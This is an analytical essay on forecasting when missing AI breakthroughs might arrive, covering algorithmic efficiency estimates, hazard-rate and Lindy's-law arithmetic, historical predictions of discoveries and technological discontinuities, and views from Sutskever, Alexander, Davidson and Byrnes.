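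Davidson doubts that larger training runs account for much of the efficiency gain in AI companies' own figures. He guesses that companies compare each year's methods with the previous year's. In his made-up example, a company trains with 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in 2025 and 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> in 2026. The old methods would have needed 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to match the 2026 model, so the new ones look about three times as efficient. Tested at the 2025 scale, they are 2.5 times as efficient. The larger run explains only a little of the gain because one year's growth is small. If companies do find large gains when they measure this way, new ideas must be arriving every year. Davidson asks companies to publish this comparison, which they haven't done. It would be the most useful single piece of evidence on the question.

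Kaplan's statement partly supports Davidson, because an old idea that helps only in larger training runs can't explain progress among models that were all trained with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, unless the runs were growing quickly below that limit. But the yearly improvements need not be breakthroughs. They can also come from skilled work that a company can schedule, such as improving the training data. Patel and Han found that data contributed more than model design, in experiments that took 2019 as their starting point, when the transformer was already standard. Their earliest text collection held about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked and upvoted. The 2025 collections draw on the whole web and use a small program, trained to predict which pages will improve a model, to select the best ones.

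Together with the transformer result, this suggests one very large idea followed by years of data work and modest refinements. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report mostly from Google DeepMind, disputes the claim about one large idea and attributes the gains largely to "many incremental changes that stack up" rather than to a few breakthroughs like the transformer. The report makes this point in passing and bases it on one earlier paper, so Gundlach's experiments deserve more weight for the years they cover. Epoch AI, whose researchers produced both the threefold and the sixfold estimates, is now less sure what those estimates measured. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, it says that most of the gain may have been better data, or that much of it may have come from scaling up a handful of changes, and that other assumptions could shift some estimates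 by close to a factor of ten.

Steady data work supports extending the trend a few years ahead. It gives weaker support to the claim that the trend usually continues when needed ideas are missing, because a trend that comes mostly from steady work has seldom been tested in that way.

### Whether good ideas need large computers

Even rare ideas would be partly predictable if experiments produced them, because a forecaster can estimate how much companies will spend on experiments. Kaplan gives methods a lot of credit but still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. These two views are consistent if compute is most useful before the final training run, when researchers use it to sort good ideas from bad.

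Sutskever's examples suggest that this sorting can take little computing power. AlexNet used two processors, and the transformer used at most 64. He told Patel that the research behind o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, was arguably not the most compute-heavy work either. He thinks that building the best possible system requires the largest computers, but proving an idea does not. Patel argues, however, that the transformer still had to be shown to work at larger scales.

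The two big changes in Gundlach and colleagues' account give each of them some support. Even among the study's tiny models, the transformer needed roughly a tenth of the LSTM's compute, while hardly any other change cut compute by half. Later refinements account for part of that lead, but a laboratory with a few processors in 2017 would still have had good reason to keep working on the transformer.

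Chinchilla scaling was harder to spot. A 2020 paper led by Kaplan had advised developers to put most of their extra compute into larger models and relatively little into more data. Over the range of sizes it tested, that advice works about as well as the later correction. It does worse only in bigger runs, so small experiments gave little warning of the error. But later researchers traced the error partly to how the paper counted parameters and to an unsuitable setting at the start of training, and correcting those required care more than computing power.

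Gundlach and colleagues add that some methods might do worse than the standard ones in small runs but better in large ones. Nobody knows how many good ideas people have discarded for this reason. Sutskever's list can't be used to estimate the number, since it contains only ideas that looked promising on the hardware their inventors had. It also includes only the processors used in the successful experiments, not those used in failed experiments elsewhere in the field.

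Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts numbers on the partnership between researchers and machines, using a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research:

rate of software progress ∝ labor<sup>0.55</sup> × research compute<sup>0.45</sup>

Progress would be about 2.8 times as fast with ten times the compute and the same staff, and about 3.5 times as fast with ten times the labor and the same compute. Increasing both tenfold would make it ten times as fast. Tadepalli applies this to METR's finding that AI accounts for 80% of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy them more compute for their experiments, and counting that extra compute separately reduces AI's share to less than half.

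The formula falls between two extremes. At one extreme, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's model of a compute slowdown omits researchers and assumes that experimental compute sets the pace of ideas. At the other, Sutskever thinks discovery does not depend on most of the large companies' compute. The exponents 0.55 and 0.45 are assumptions about ordinary research at a language-model company, so they are not evidence for either his view or his rivals' view of the discovery he has in mind.

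A lack of hardware can also delay the benefits of an idea after somebody has found it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* works through an extreme case in which a better algorithm has no effect until training runs are large enough to take advantage of it. A burst of discoveries would then bring only a limited gain at first, and the rest would come only as fast as new chips were delivered. In that case, a compute forecast would predict fairly well when new ideas would bring benefits, even if it could not predict when they would be discovered.

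To the extent that ideas follow experiments, a forecast of compute is also a forecast of ideas, but mainly of the kind that the experimenters are looking for. Most experimental compute belongs to companies that are improving language models and, by Alexander's own account, would be reluctant to gamble on a replacement. Ten times as much compute should therefore bring many more refinements. It may matter more for finding Sutskever's principle that a test the size of the original transformer's now fits on about two processors, so thousands of small groups could run one. That should bring the discovery forward, but nobody knows how far, because compute statistics don't distinguish the experiments that might lead to it from all the others.

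## How predictable the wait for a breakthrough is

The date of a breakthrough can be forecast to some extent, even though nobody can say which experiment will produce it. Physicists cannot predict when a particular radioactive atom will decay, for example, but they know how likely it is to last another hour. For discoveries, the spread of likely dates depends mainly on how many ideas are missing and whether anyone knows how often such ideas are found. Simple arithmetic helps show how wide a forecast should be, including Sutskever's "5 to 20" years.

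### One breakthrough at a known rate

Suppose a breakthrough has a 10% chance of happening in any year, given that it has not happened yet. That yearly chance is its hazard rate. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* suggests a similar rate for AI, estimating that breakthroughs big enough to break the trend in automated software engineering come about every ten years, not every couple of years. The chance of still waiting is 90% after one year and 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% after two. In general,

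chance of waiting longer than t years = 0.9<sup>t</sup>

If a breakthrough has a constant 10% chance of arriving each year, the chance that it has not yet arrived falls to 50% after about 6.6 years and to 10% after about 21.9 years. The 10th percentile of the wait is 1 year and the 90th is 21.9 years, about 22 times as long. This ratio is the same for any single breakthrough with a constant hazard rate, because changing the rate multiplies both figures by the same factor. Statisticians call this pattern the exponential distribution. Even a forecaster who knew that the rate was exactly 10% would have to give an 80% interval from late 2027 to late 2048.

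The time already spent waiting also doesn't change the forecast, because the forecaster here knows the rate from the start. If five years pass without the breakthrough, the chance of it arriving in the sixth year is still 10%, and the median further wait is still 6.6 years.

### Several breakthroughs in a row

If a milestone needs several ideas that researchers can only find in order, short and long waits partly cancel out. In the table, the whole sequence takes 10 years on average, and only the number of steps varies.

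| Ideas needed | Average wait for each | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile | 90th ÷ 10th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 years | 1.1 years | 6.9 years | 23.0 years | 22 |
| 4 | 2.5 years | 4.4 years | 9.2 years | 16.7 years | 3.8 |
| 10 | 1 year | 6.2 years | 9.7 years | 14.2 years | 2.3 |
| 100 | 5 weeks | 8.7 years | 10.0 years | 11.3 years | 1.3 |

If a breakthrough needs k ideas, the standard deviation of the total wait (a measure of how far outcomes typically fall from the average) is 1 ÷ √k of the average wait. That is 100% for one idea, 50% for four and 10% for a hundred. A hundred small discoveries would look like a smooth trend to someone who sees only the total, although each is as unpredictable, relative to its average wait, as a single large one.

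Redwood Research argues that departures from the trend in AI as a whole should become rarer as the field grows and produces more ideas, because more of the luck averages out. This argument is weaker if a few ideas, perhaps including the transformer, account for most of the progress.

The narrow ranges at the bottom of the table also depend on knowing the rate. If the hundred ideas take an average of 10 weeks each instead of 5, the whole sequence takes about 20 years, and a forecast of 8.7 to 11.3 years is far too low. Random variation averages out over many steps, but an error in the estimated average carries through to the total. Cotra made this kind of mistake in her forecast when she underestimated how fast methods improve.

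### When nobody knows the rate

Nobody knows the yearly chance of discovering a missing principle of learning, so a year without the discovery is evidence that the chance is lower than previously thought. Suppose a forecaster thinks the yearly chance is equally likely to be 10% or 50%. A year without the discovery had a 90% chance of happening if the yearly chance is 10%, and a 50% chance if it is 50%. After such a year, the forecaster should give the 10% figure a probability of 90 ÷ (90 + 50), or 64%. The chance of a discovery in the next year then drops from 30% to about 24%, and after three years without a discovery it is about 16%.

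A forecaster with no idea of the rate has to consider every possible value. The classic method is Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession. After n failures and no successes, it puts the chance that the next attempt fails at (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). But the result depends on what counts as one attempt. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) gives the example of two seismologists in a region that has had no earthquake for a decade. One treats the decade as a single attempt and gets a 67% chance of another quiet decade, while the other treats it as ten one-year attempts and gets 52%.

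Their remedy is to cut time into ever smaller pieces, and the answer settles at 50%. For a quiet spell of any length t<sub>0</sub>, the same procedure gives

chance of waiting longer than t = t<sub>0</sub> ÷ (t<sub>0</sub> + t)

If t<sub>0</sub> is the time already elapsed, the remaining wait has a 75% chance of exceeding t<sub>0</sub> ÷ 3, a 50% chance of exceeding t<sub>0</sub>, and a 25% chance of exceeding 3t<sub>0</sub>. The middle half of the forecast therefore runs from t<sub>0</sub> ÷ 3 to 3t<sub>0</sub>. An 80% interval runs from t<sub>0</sub> ÷ 9 to 9t<sub>0</sub>, so its upper end is 81 times its lower end, compared with 22 times for a single breakthrough at a known rate.

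The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott reached the same formula in a different way while visiting the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old. As Caves recounts in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, Gott reasoned that there was nothing special about the moment of his visit, so there was a 50% chance that it fell in the middle half of the Wall's life. That meant a 50% chance that the Wall would last between 2⅔ and 24 more years, and it came down after 20.

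The success is less impressive than it sounds. Caves (2008) accepts that half of all things observed at random moments are in the first half of their lives, but points out that this holds only while the observer does not know their ages. Once the observer knows a thing's age, the forecast depends entirely on their prior beliefs about how long such things last. In an extreme case, someone who knows that a ten-year lease began six years ago knows that four years are left and does not need Gott's formula.

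Caves also gives a case in which the formula did worse than common sense. In 1996 the Chicago White Sox had not won baseball's World Series since 1917. The formula gave them a 10% chance of winning by 2005, because a long drought implied a low rate of winning. Treating them as one of 30 clubs with equal chances each year would have given 26%. They won in 2005. One result can't show which estimate was better, but the second was based on the number of clubs, which is relevant and which the formula leaves out. Caves concludes that the formula suits only cases in which no natural time scale is known.

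AI research is not quite such a case, because forecasters know how long some earlier waits lasted, how many people are searching, and roughly how fast they can run experiments. The formula is still a reasonable starting point for someone who distrusts all of this.

### Which breakthroughs to count

Alexander uses this formula, which he calls Lindy's law, to argue in Astral Codex Ten that new paradigms needn't take long. The law is a rule of thumb that things which don't wear out tend to last about as long again as they already have, and he applies it to the period without another breakthrough. In May 2026, nine years had passed since the transformer, so Alexander expected an equally revolutionary idea in another nine, with a 25% chance that it would come within three. For something as revolutionary as deep learning, which he dates to 2010, he expected a wait of sixteen years, with a 25% chance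 that it would come within five. He points out that people who think language models will suffice also expect AGI in about three to five years.

The same formula makes very long waits equally likely. It gives a 25% chance that the next transformer takes more than 27 years, until after 2053, and a 25% chance that the next deep learning takes more than 48 years, until after 2074. Alexander's calculation is a good reply to anyone who assumes that a missing paradigm puts AGI safely far away, but it is no reason to expect a new paradigm soon.

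The "nine more years" is a median, but some versions of Lindy's law concern the average. Under the formula above, the average wait is infinite because very long waits are too likely. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), a paper on how long signals from alien technology might last, derives the distribution that results when average remaining life is proportional to age. If the two are equal, the chance of waiting longer than t is the square of the earlier fraction. After nine years without a breakthrough, the average further wait is then nine years, but the median is only 3.7 years, less than half the median under the formula above.

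The choice of events matters even more. Alexander lists landmarks in 1967 (multi-layer networks), 2010 (deep learning), 2017 (transformers), 2022 (chatbots trained on human feedback) and 2024 (reasoning before answering), but his calculation uses one at a time. Sevilla and Erdil recommend a formula that uses several:

chance of no breakthrough in the next t years = (T ÷ (T + t))<sup>S</sup>

S is the number of past breakthroughs and T the time since the earliest of them. With one event, this becomes the previous formula. Applied to different selections from Alexander's list, it gives these waits from 2026:

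| Landmarks counted | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 only | 0.7 years | 2 years | 6 years |
| 2010, 2017, 2022, 2024 | 1.2 years | 3 years | 7 years |
| All five since 1967 | 3.5 years | 9 years | 19 years |
| 2017 only (Alexander) | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| 1967, 2010, 2017 | 6 years | 15 years | 35 years |
| 2010 only (Alexander) | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |

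The median wait ranges from 2 to 16 years, and the formula doesn't determine which row applies. That depends on how large the missing idea is, which Sutskever and Alexander disagree about. The top rows apply if present models need only a change about as large as the introduction of reasoning, while the bottom rows are closer if the models need a different way of learning.

Another difficulty is that people recognize breakthroughs late. The list contains ideas that had been shown to work by 2026, so it would leave out a correct idea published in 2025 whose importance nobody had noticed. In that case the discovery would already have been made, and only its effects would be still to come.

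Both of Alexander's calculations also assume that the missing idea belongs to a class with earlier members. If nothing comparable has ever happened, the count of years without success should start when people began to look. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) does this for AGI, counting from the 1956 Dartmouth workshop that launched the field. Under Laplace's rule, 64 years of failure by the end of 2020 would give a 20% chance of success by the end of 2036. But the rule would also have given a 50% chance of AGI in the first year and over 90% within a decade. Davidson considers this absurdly optimistic for so ambitious a technology and sets the first year's chance at about 1 in 300, based on judgments about comparable projects. This amounts to adding about 300 imaginary years of failure to the 64 real ones, and it cuts the chance by 2036 to 4%.

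The calculation includes so many imaginary years that the failure to build AGI since 1956 has little effect on the result. The low figure comes mostly from Davidson's beliefs about hard technologies in general. Davidson also deliberately left out everything AI research has achieved, so the estimate is now at most a starting point.

### Counting insights instead of years

In 2018 the Median Group, a small research organization, tried to measure progress toward AI by counting discoveries. According to *More Insight Timelines*, the group's list of the insights behind current AI goes back to China's Han dynasty, which ended in 220. Epoch AI says the model built on that list includes discoveries at least as significant as the LSTM, the transformer's predecessor, and fits a straight line to their cumulative number since 1945. The user guesses what fraction of the necessary insights people have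 already found, and the model extends the line to estimate when they will have found the rest.

Suppose, for simplicity, that the count started from zero in 1945. A user who thinks people have found four-fifths of the insights would conclude that those took 81 years and that the last fifth will take about 20 more, until roughly 2047. A user who thinks people have found half would expect to wait another 81 years, until around 2107. The historical data supply only the pace of discovery, so the forecast also depends on the user's guess about the fraction already found.

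Users who don't want to guess how many insights are needed in total can have the model spread its probability over many possible totals, using a Pareto distribution. Lindy's law rests on the same family of heavy-tailed curves, so the more insights researchers have already found, the more are likely to be missing. In Epoch AI's summary, the result is a 4% chance of transformative AI or AGI by 2030, 8% by 2050 and 15% by 2100, with a median after the year 3000. At a constant pace, a wait until 3000 would mean finding more than twelve times as many further insights as researchers found between 1945 and January 2023, when Epoch AI published its review. Nothing in the history of the field shows that so many are missing, and the late date comes from the choice of curve.

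The count has other problems. It depends on someone's judgment of which ideas are as significant as the LSTM, and recent ideas may look minor only because nobody has built on them yet. Every idea on the list counts equally, although one transformer may matter more than dozens of refinements. The model also leaves out computing power entirely. Epoch AI's staff rated how much they trusted five formal timeline models, and gave this one an average weight of 3%, compared with 50% for Cotra's. They were right to discount its dates. The list itself is more useful, because it suggests that the field as a whole has produced sizable ideas at a fairly steady rate, even if the date of any particular one is unpredictable.

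### Rates that rise or fall

The discussion so far has assumed a constant hazard rate, known or unknown. But researchers tend to find easy ideas first, which should lower the rate, and adding researchers should raise it. Alexander accepts the first point but replies that fields usually gain researchers as they age, which keeps the time between advances roughly constant. AI has gained researchers at an unprecedented pace, and AI systems may soon do some of the research themselves. He therefore regards his estimates as an upper bound on the wait.

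The likely wait depends heavily on whether the yearly chance of a breakthrough rises or falls. If the chance stays at 5% per year, the median wait is about 13.5 years. If it starts at 5% and grows by a tenth of its value each year, the median falls to about nine years. If it shrinks by a tenth each year, the chance that the breakthrough ever comes is only about 40%, so the wait has no median.

Davidson shows the effect of growing effort by changing what counts as an attempt. His central estimate for AGI by 2036 is 4% when each attempt is a calendar year, 8% when it is a percentage increase in the total work researchers have done, and 15% when it is an increase in the computation used for the largest AI systems. The estimates rise because research and computation were both growing so fast that the next 16 years would contain far more attempts than an average stretch of the past. In these estimates,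 effort of any kind counts toward the goal, but effort spent refining language models may do little to hasten the discovery of a different principle.

### What "5 to 20" would mean

Sutskever's upper figure is four times his lower one. If he meant the range as an 80% interval, it doesn't fit the wait for a single breakthrough that arrives at a known, constant rate, because the 90th percentile of that wait is 22 times the 10th. The total wait for four breakthroughs in a row, averaging three years each, comes close, with a 10th percentile of 5.2 years, a median of 11 and a 90th percentile of 20.

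That is awkward for a researcher who says one principle is missing, but other patterns give nearly the same range with a single breakthrough. Suppose the discovery takes seven years on average, and turning it into a working system takes a fixed period of a little over four years. The 80% interval is again 5 to 20 years. A discovery rate that climbs steadily from zero also narrows the range, cutting the ratio between the ends of the interval for a single breakthrough from 22 to about 4.7. Someone who already has half of an idea and expects the rest to become easier to find each year might assume a rate like this.

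If he meant "5 to 20" years as the middle half of his distribution, the range looks much more like the wait for one memoryless breakthrough, where the 75th percentile is 4.8 times the 25th. With an average wait of 15 years, those percentiles are 4.3 and 20.8 years. There is also a 10% chance of success by the middle of 2027 and a 10% chance of waiting until after 2060, neither of which a listener would guess from "5 to 20".

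On either reading, Sutskever's range is narrower than the time elapsed alone would justify. When the rate of breakthroughs is unknown, the top of the middle half is 9 times the bottom, and the top of the 80% interval is 81 times the bottom. So either Sutskever knows something that makes the wait more predictable, such as a promising result at SSI, or his range is too narrow, and we can't tell which from the arithmetic.

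Lifland's trend-based forecast from the end of December 2025 is far wider. Its 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles are mid-2027, mid-2032 and 2085, or waits of 1.5, 6.5 and 59 years, so the longest wait is about 39 times the shortest. The forecast is also for a different milestone, an automated coder instead of a human-like learner. Lifland explains the width in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*. The model extends the growth of METR's time horizons and gave a 90th percentile of 2062. Lifland then lengthened the whole forecast, mainly to account for unknown mistakes in the model and possible shortages of training data, which moved the 90th percentile to 2085.

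Part of such a long tail comes from the possibility of a long wait for new ideas. In the same article, Kokotajlo calls continual learning and data efficiency the two most plausible limits of present methods. He thinks AI might match people at both within a few years, but would not be surprised if recent progress had covered only a small fraction of the distance. A trend forecaster who takes that possibility seriously has to give some probability to a long search, and still plenty to the trend continuing. The combined forecast can cover a wider range of dates than either forecast alone.

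A forecast that rests on a future discovery is not necessarily vaguer than one that rests on a trend, though people often assume it is. Lifland's trend-based forecast has a wider range than Sutskever's discovery-based one, both in years and in proportion. This may only mean that Lifland thought harder about being wrong than Sutskever did in a short podcast answer.

### A year without the breakthrough

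The forecasts also differ in how they should change when a year passes and the milestone has not arrived.

| Basis of the forecast | Median wait now | Median wait after a year | Predicted date |
|---|---|---|---|
| One breakthrough at a known 10% a year | 6.6 years | 6.6 years | One year later |
| Unknown rate, nine years since the last breakthrough | 9 years | 10 years | Two years later |
| Four unseen steps averaging three years each | 11 years | 10 years | Unchanged |
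| A trend that stays on its line | 6.5 years | 5.5 years | Unchanged |

With four unseen steps, the predicted date stays the same because outsiders assume that researchers have probably made some progress that they can't see. If outsiders learned that nobody had completed any of the steps, the median wait would go back to 11 years. Learning that one step was complete would cut it to about eight.

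When breakthroughs are rare, a year without one is weak evidence about how often they occur. If the chance of a breakthrough is 10% a year, nine years in ten will pass without one on average. Davidson, answering comments on Open Philanthropy's announcement of his 2021 report, said that his overall estimate of 8% for AGI by 2036 would fall to about 4% if there were still no AGI at the end of 2028. Nearly all of that drop comes from having eight years left instead of sixteen, since the implied chance per year hardly changes.

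By the same arithmetic, Sutskever should repeat "5 to 20" years every year if he expects one breakthrough at a known rate and has not found it, even though this would look like evasion. If he believes several steps remain and SSI is completing them, both numbers should fall by about a year each year, and faster if the work goes well. If he never knew the rate, each year without a breakthrough should make both numbers larger.

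## Past predictions of discoveries, and the time from idea to use

Calculating the odds of a discovery only makes sense if people can forecast discoveries. The philosopher of science Karl Popper argued in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) that they can't. He was writing against thinkers such as Marx, who claimed to have found laws that determine the next stage of history. Popper reasoned that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history, and that nobody can predict this growth by rational or scientific methods, so nobody can predict the course of history either.

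### What Popper's argument rules out

Popper's case depends on the premise that we cannot predict future knowledge. He defended it in a preface, arguing that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow" (quoted at length in the blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?*). For example, anyone who had known in 1957 exactly how the internet would work would already have made the discovery. Popper conceded that this argument was not a proof, and he later published a formal argument that no predictor, whether a scientist or a calculating machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods.

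If he is right, nobody can predict the content of the principle Sutskever is looking for, because a researcher who could describe it in full would already have it. But forecasting a date requires much less knowledge. Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* points out that some people at the beginning of the twentieth century predicted television without understanding how to make a television set. Someone can likewise predict a machine that learns as well as a person without knowing how it will work.

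The same article also rejects Popper's argument outright, because he merely defined future knowledge as knowledge that nobody has yet. A professor who tells students that they can't know the answers to questions whose answers they don't know hasn't shown that the exam contains any such questions. This objection is logically right but doesn't help forecasters much, because the article still expects unforeseen discoveries to influence history, as does almost everybody in AI.

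Popper accepted predictions of what will happen under stated conditions. He claimed to rule out predicting history only to the extent that new knowledge influences it. Read strictly, his claim would rule out predicting when a human-like learner will be built, but his reasoning doesn't support that conclusion, because someone can know roughly how often discoveries of a certain kind occur without knowing what any of them will be.

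Another of Popper's arguments, that a trend is not a law, is a bigger problem for people who extend trends. A trend may stop or reverse when the conditions behind it change. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he held that astronomers can predict eclipses only because the solar system is isolated and repetitive. McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, gives the example of Thomas Malthus, who predicted mass starvation from population growth and limited resources. Malthus could not have known what people would later learn about producing food, and he implicitly assumed that there would be too few discoveries to matter. People who extend METR's graph also rely on an assumption about discoveries, which is that they will keep coming.

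### Wright, Fermi and Rutherford

Yudkowsky's essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) collects cases in which the people closest to a discovery failed to predict it. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew in 1903. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from atoms as "moonshine".

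These stories are weaker evidence than they seem. We know of Wilbur Wright's remark only from his own recollection in a 1908 speech. He had made it after a disappointing season of glider tests, so it may reflect a bad mood more than a considered forecast. Fermi's 90% left a 10% chance of success, and events that a good forecaster gives a 10% chance should happen one time in ten. Yudkowsky believes Fermi also said a year later that net power from fission, if possible at all, was fifty years off, but says he has lost the source.

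Rutherford spoke five years before anyone discovered nuclear fission, when physicists split atoms by laboriously bombarding them with particles. He was right that this method would never be a practical source of power. But the physicist Leo Szilard, irritated by a newspaper report of the speech, soon thought of a chain reaction in which each split atom releases neutrons that split others. He didn't know which element would work, so he still could not have given a reliable date, which depended on a fact about uranium that nobody had discovered.

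These predictions are also a biased sample, because people retell them for being so badly wrong. Yudkowsky grants that others said flight was decades away when it really was. He argues that not seeing how to do something feels the same two years before a success as it does fifty years before. If experts say "fifty years" equally often in both situations, a listener can't use the prediction to tell which situation they are in. Testing this would require predictions made at many different distances from success, but nearly all of Yudkowsky's examples come from the last few years before one. People have also predicted success too early, as Moravec did when he expected human-level AI by about 2010.

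Yudkowsky's better argument is that the date of an invention depends on what the best-informed group knows, while most observers judge by what they themselves know. Three months before his reactor ran, Fermi could see how to build it, but a physicist outside the project might still have thought it was fifty years away. Similarly, if other researchers can't see how to build a human-like learner, that is only weak evidence that SSI can't. But Wilbur Wright belonged to the leading group, and his prediction two years before the flight was still wrong. Sutskever's position therefore adds some weight to his estimate if success is months away, but much less if it is a decade away.

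Yudkowsky also proposed a way to test forecasters. At a conference where several well-known researchers agreed that AGI was very far off, he asked them to name the least impressive feat that they were very confident AI could not manage within two years. After a silence, one named unloading a dishwasher without breaking anything. Another named scoring 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas, sentences that require common sense to tell what a pronoun refers to. Programs then scored 50% to 60%, and within months a paper reported up to 70%. Yudkowsky argues that anyone who can say what will be impossible in ten years should find it easy to say what will be impossible in two. Sutskever could put his public estimate to the same test by naming things that current methods will still be unable to do in 2028.

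Predictions of AI itself offer a larger sample. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analyzed 95 dated predictions of human-level AI, going back to 1950. More than a third gave a date 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made, and experts' dates were similar to non-experts'. A cynical explanation is that people choose a date about 20 years away because it is soon enough to attract interest but too distant for anyone to check whether they were right.

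The clustering doesn't prove bias on its own, since a forecaster who expects one breakthrough at a constant rate should give the same wait every year. But many of the predicted dates have passed. If the median wait had been 20 years from the Dartmouth workshop in 1956, the chance of still waiting 70 years later would have been about 9%. The early forecasters probably either overestimated the rate or didn't see that it would be much lower while computers were small. Sutskever could appeal to the second explanation, since he thinks computers are now large enough.

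### Conjectures and sudden jumps

Mathematics has a better record of how long ideas take, because its problems often have a known start date. Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* analyzed conjectures that researchers had collected from Wikipedia in 2014 and checked again in 2020. It included unsolved conjectures, counting one that had been open for 50 years as lasting at least 50 years. The results closely fit a model in which an open conjecture has the same chance of being resolved each year, with half resolved within 117 years.

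That is a yearly chance of about 0.6% for each conjecture. Someone with a list of 100 such problems could expect about six solutions in the next decade without any idea what the proofs would be. Popper's argument doesn't rule out this kind of forecast. A forecast for any single conjecture is much vaguer, with an 11% chance of a solution within 20 years.

Sutskever's principle may be easier to find than a famous proof. Conjectures settled within a month rarely become famous, so a list from Wikipedia probably exaggerates the typical wait. Bergal also suspects an error in the other direction, since people may have forgotten old conjectures that nobody solved. The past rate may no longer apply to mathematics, because AI has begun to settle old problems such as the Jacobian conjecture, as Fortune (2026) reported in July. The comparison is most useful as a warning that a clearly stated problem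 can stay open for a century, even with a great reward for solving it and many clever people working on it.

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) looked for sudden jumps in 38 technological trends, chosen because they seemed likely to contain one. The trends included the height of buildings and the power of explosives. The investigation measured each jump in years of ordinary progress. For example, if a record stands at 600 and normally rises by 2 a year, reaching 800 five years later is 100 years of progress in five, or a jump of 95 years.

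Only ten events produced a jump of more than a century that clearly broke with the earlier trend. Such jumps appeared in 12 of the 38 trends, or 32%, and accounted for an average of 14% of a trend's total progress. Because the researchers picked trends that looked promising, AI Impacts treats these rates as loose upper limits for technology in general. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a separate count on LessWrong, found big jumps in 12 of 50 technologies, or 24%. Its author supposes that only a third of those would pass the stricter test, which would lower the share to 8%.

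Most of the ten events were not discoveries in Sutskever's sense. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes each one. The steamship *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, apparently because its engineer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, thought building it was a good idea. The first nonstop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the best ocean liner. Airplanes had been getting faster for years but had lacked the range to cross the ocean. An observer who compared the trends for rockets and airplanes could have predicted the sudden arrival of intercontinental missiles.

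Two of the ten depended on major advances in basic science, and they look more like what Sutskever expects. One was nuclear weapons. Chemical explosives had become about four times as powerful for their weight over roughly a thousand years, and the first nuclear weapons then improved on that by a factor of more than 2,000. The other was a superconductor, a material that carries electricity without resistance when cold enough. After 1957, physicists took the leading theory to rule out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin. In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that superconducted at about that temperature, and the next year a related one worked above 90 kelvin. A forecaster relying on the trend in explosives or the theory of superconductivity would have missed the jump that followed.

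Important discoveries can also happen without a sudden jump. AlexNet put image-recognition accuracy less than ten years ahead of its previous trend, though the comparison is rough because it used only two years of earlier competition results. This suggests that a new idea may first appear as a good result in one contest and change the rate of progress afterward. The study's finding that large jumps are uncommon is somewhat reassuring for people who plan for gradual progress, but it doesn't show how often important ideas appear.

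### From a first success to a working system

Even someone who knew the date of the discovery would have to add the time it takes to make the idea useful, and that time has varied widely.

| First step | Later success | Gap | What took the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation becomes widely known, 1986 | AlexNet, 2012 | 26 years | Waiting for faster computers and more data |
| Powered flight, 1903 | Nonstop Atlantic flight, 1919 | 16 years | Extending the range from hundreds of feet to about 1,600 miles |
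| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | First lasting cable, 1866 | 8 years | Mostly finding support after the first cable failed |
| Nuclear fission, 1938 | Atomic bomb, 1945 | 7 years | A project costing about $23 billion in 2018 dollars |
| Transformer, 2017 | ChatGPT, 2022 | 5 years | Larger training runs and training on human feedback |
| Ceramic superconductor, 1986 | One that works above 90 kelvin, 1987 | 1 year | Trying similar materials |

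Backpropagation calculates how each number inside a neural network should change to reduce the network's error. Developers still use it to train language models. The idea existed decades before computers were powerful enough for it, which fits Sutskever's account of the 1990s. The table includes only ideas that eventually worked, so readers can't use it to estimate the odds that a promising idea will fail.

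Alexander expects the next gap between idea and use to be short. In Astral Codex Ten, he argues that most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT went into scaling up, and that companies have now scaled up.

This is a good argument against another delay as long as AlexNet's, but the history of ChatGPT only partly supports it. OpenAI had trained GPT-3 by mid-2020, three years after the transformer. ChatGPT came another two and a half years later, and researchers spent part of that time learning to turn a text predictor into an assistant. Alexander's own list of landmarks includes training on human feedback as a separate advance. Developers were also still learning how to scale. In 2022, the Chinchilla paper corrected Kaplan's 2020 advice on how to divide compute between model size and data. A new kind of learner would need its own scaling rules, which nobody can work out before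 that learner exists.

Managers would also have to take hardware away from products that earn money. SSI doesn't have that conflict, but it has less hardware.

### Byrnes's case for a very short transition

Steven Byrnes expects a much faster transition than Alexander does. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he predicts that a brain-like learning algorithm will go from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence in at most two years, and possibly within a single training run. He thinks that once the method does anything impressive, reaching superintelligence will take zero to 30 more person-years of research. Six researchers could do 30 person-years of work in five years, and 60 people at a large company could do it in six months if they could divide it up. By contrast, Byrnes says *AI 2027* forecasts that a comparable step will take millions of person-years.

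Byrnes's main reason is that he believes intelligence has a fairly simple core, which the brain has and language models lack. He also thinks it needs little hardware, and guesses that one consumer graphics card could train a system to human level and run it at human speed. Because developers could run much of the training in parallel, it might take a couple of weeks, rather than the decades a person needs to grow up.

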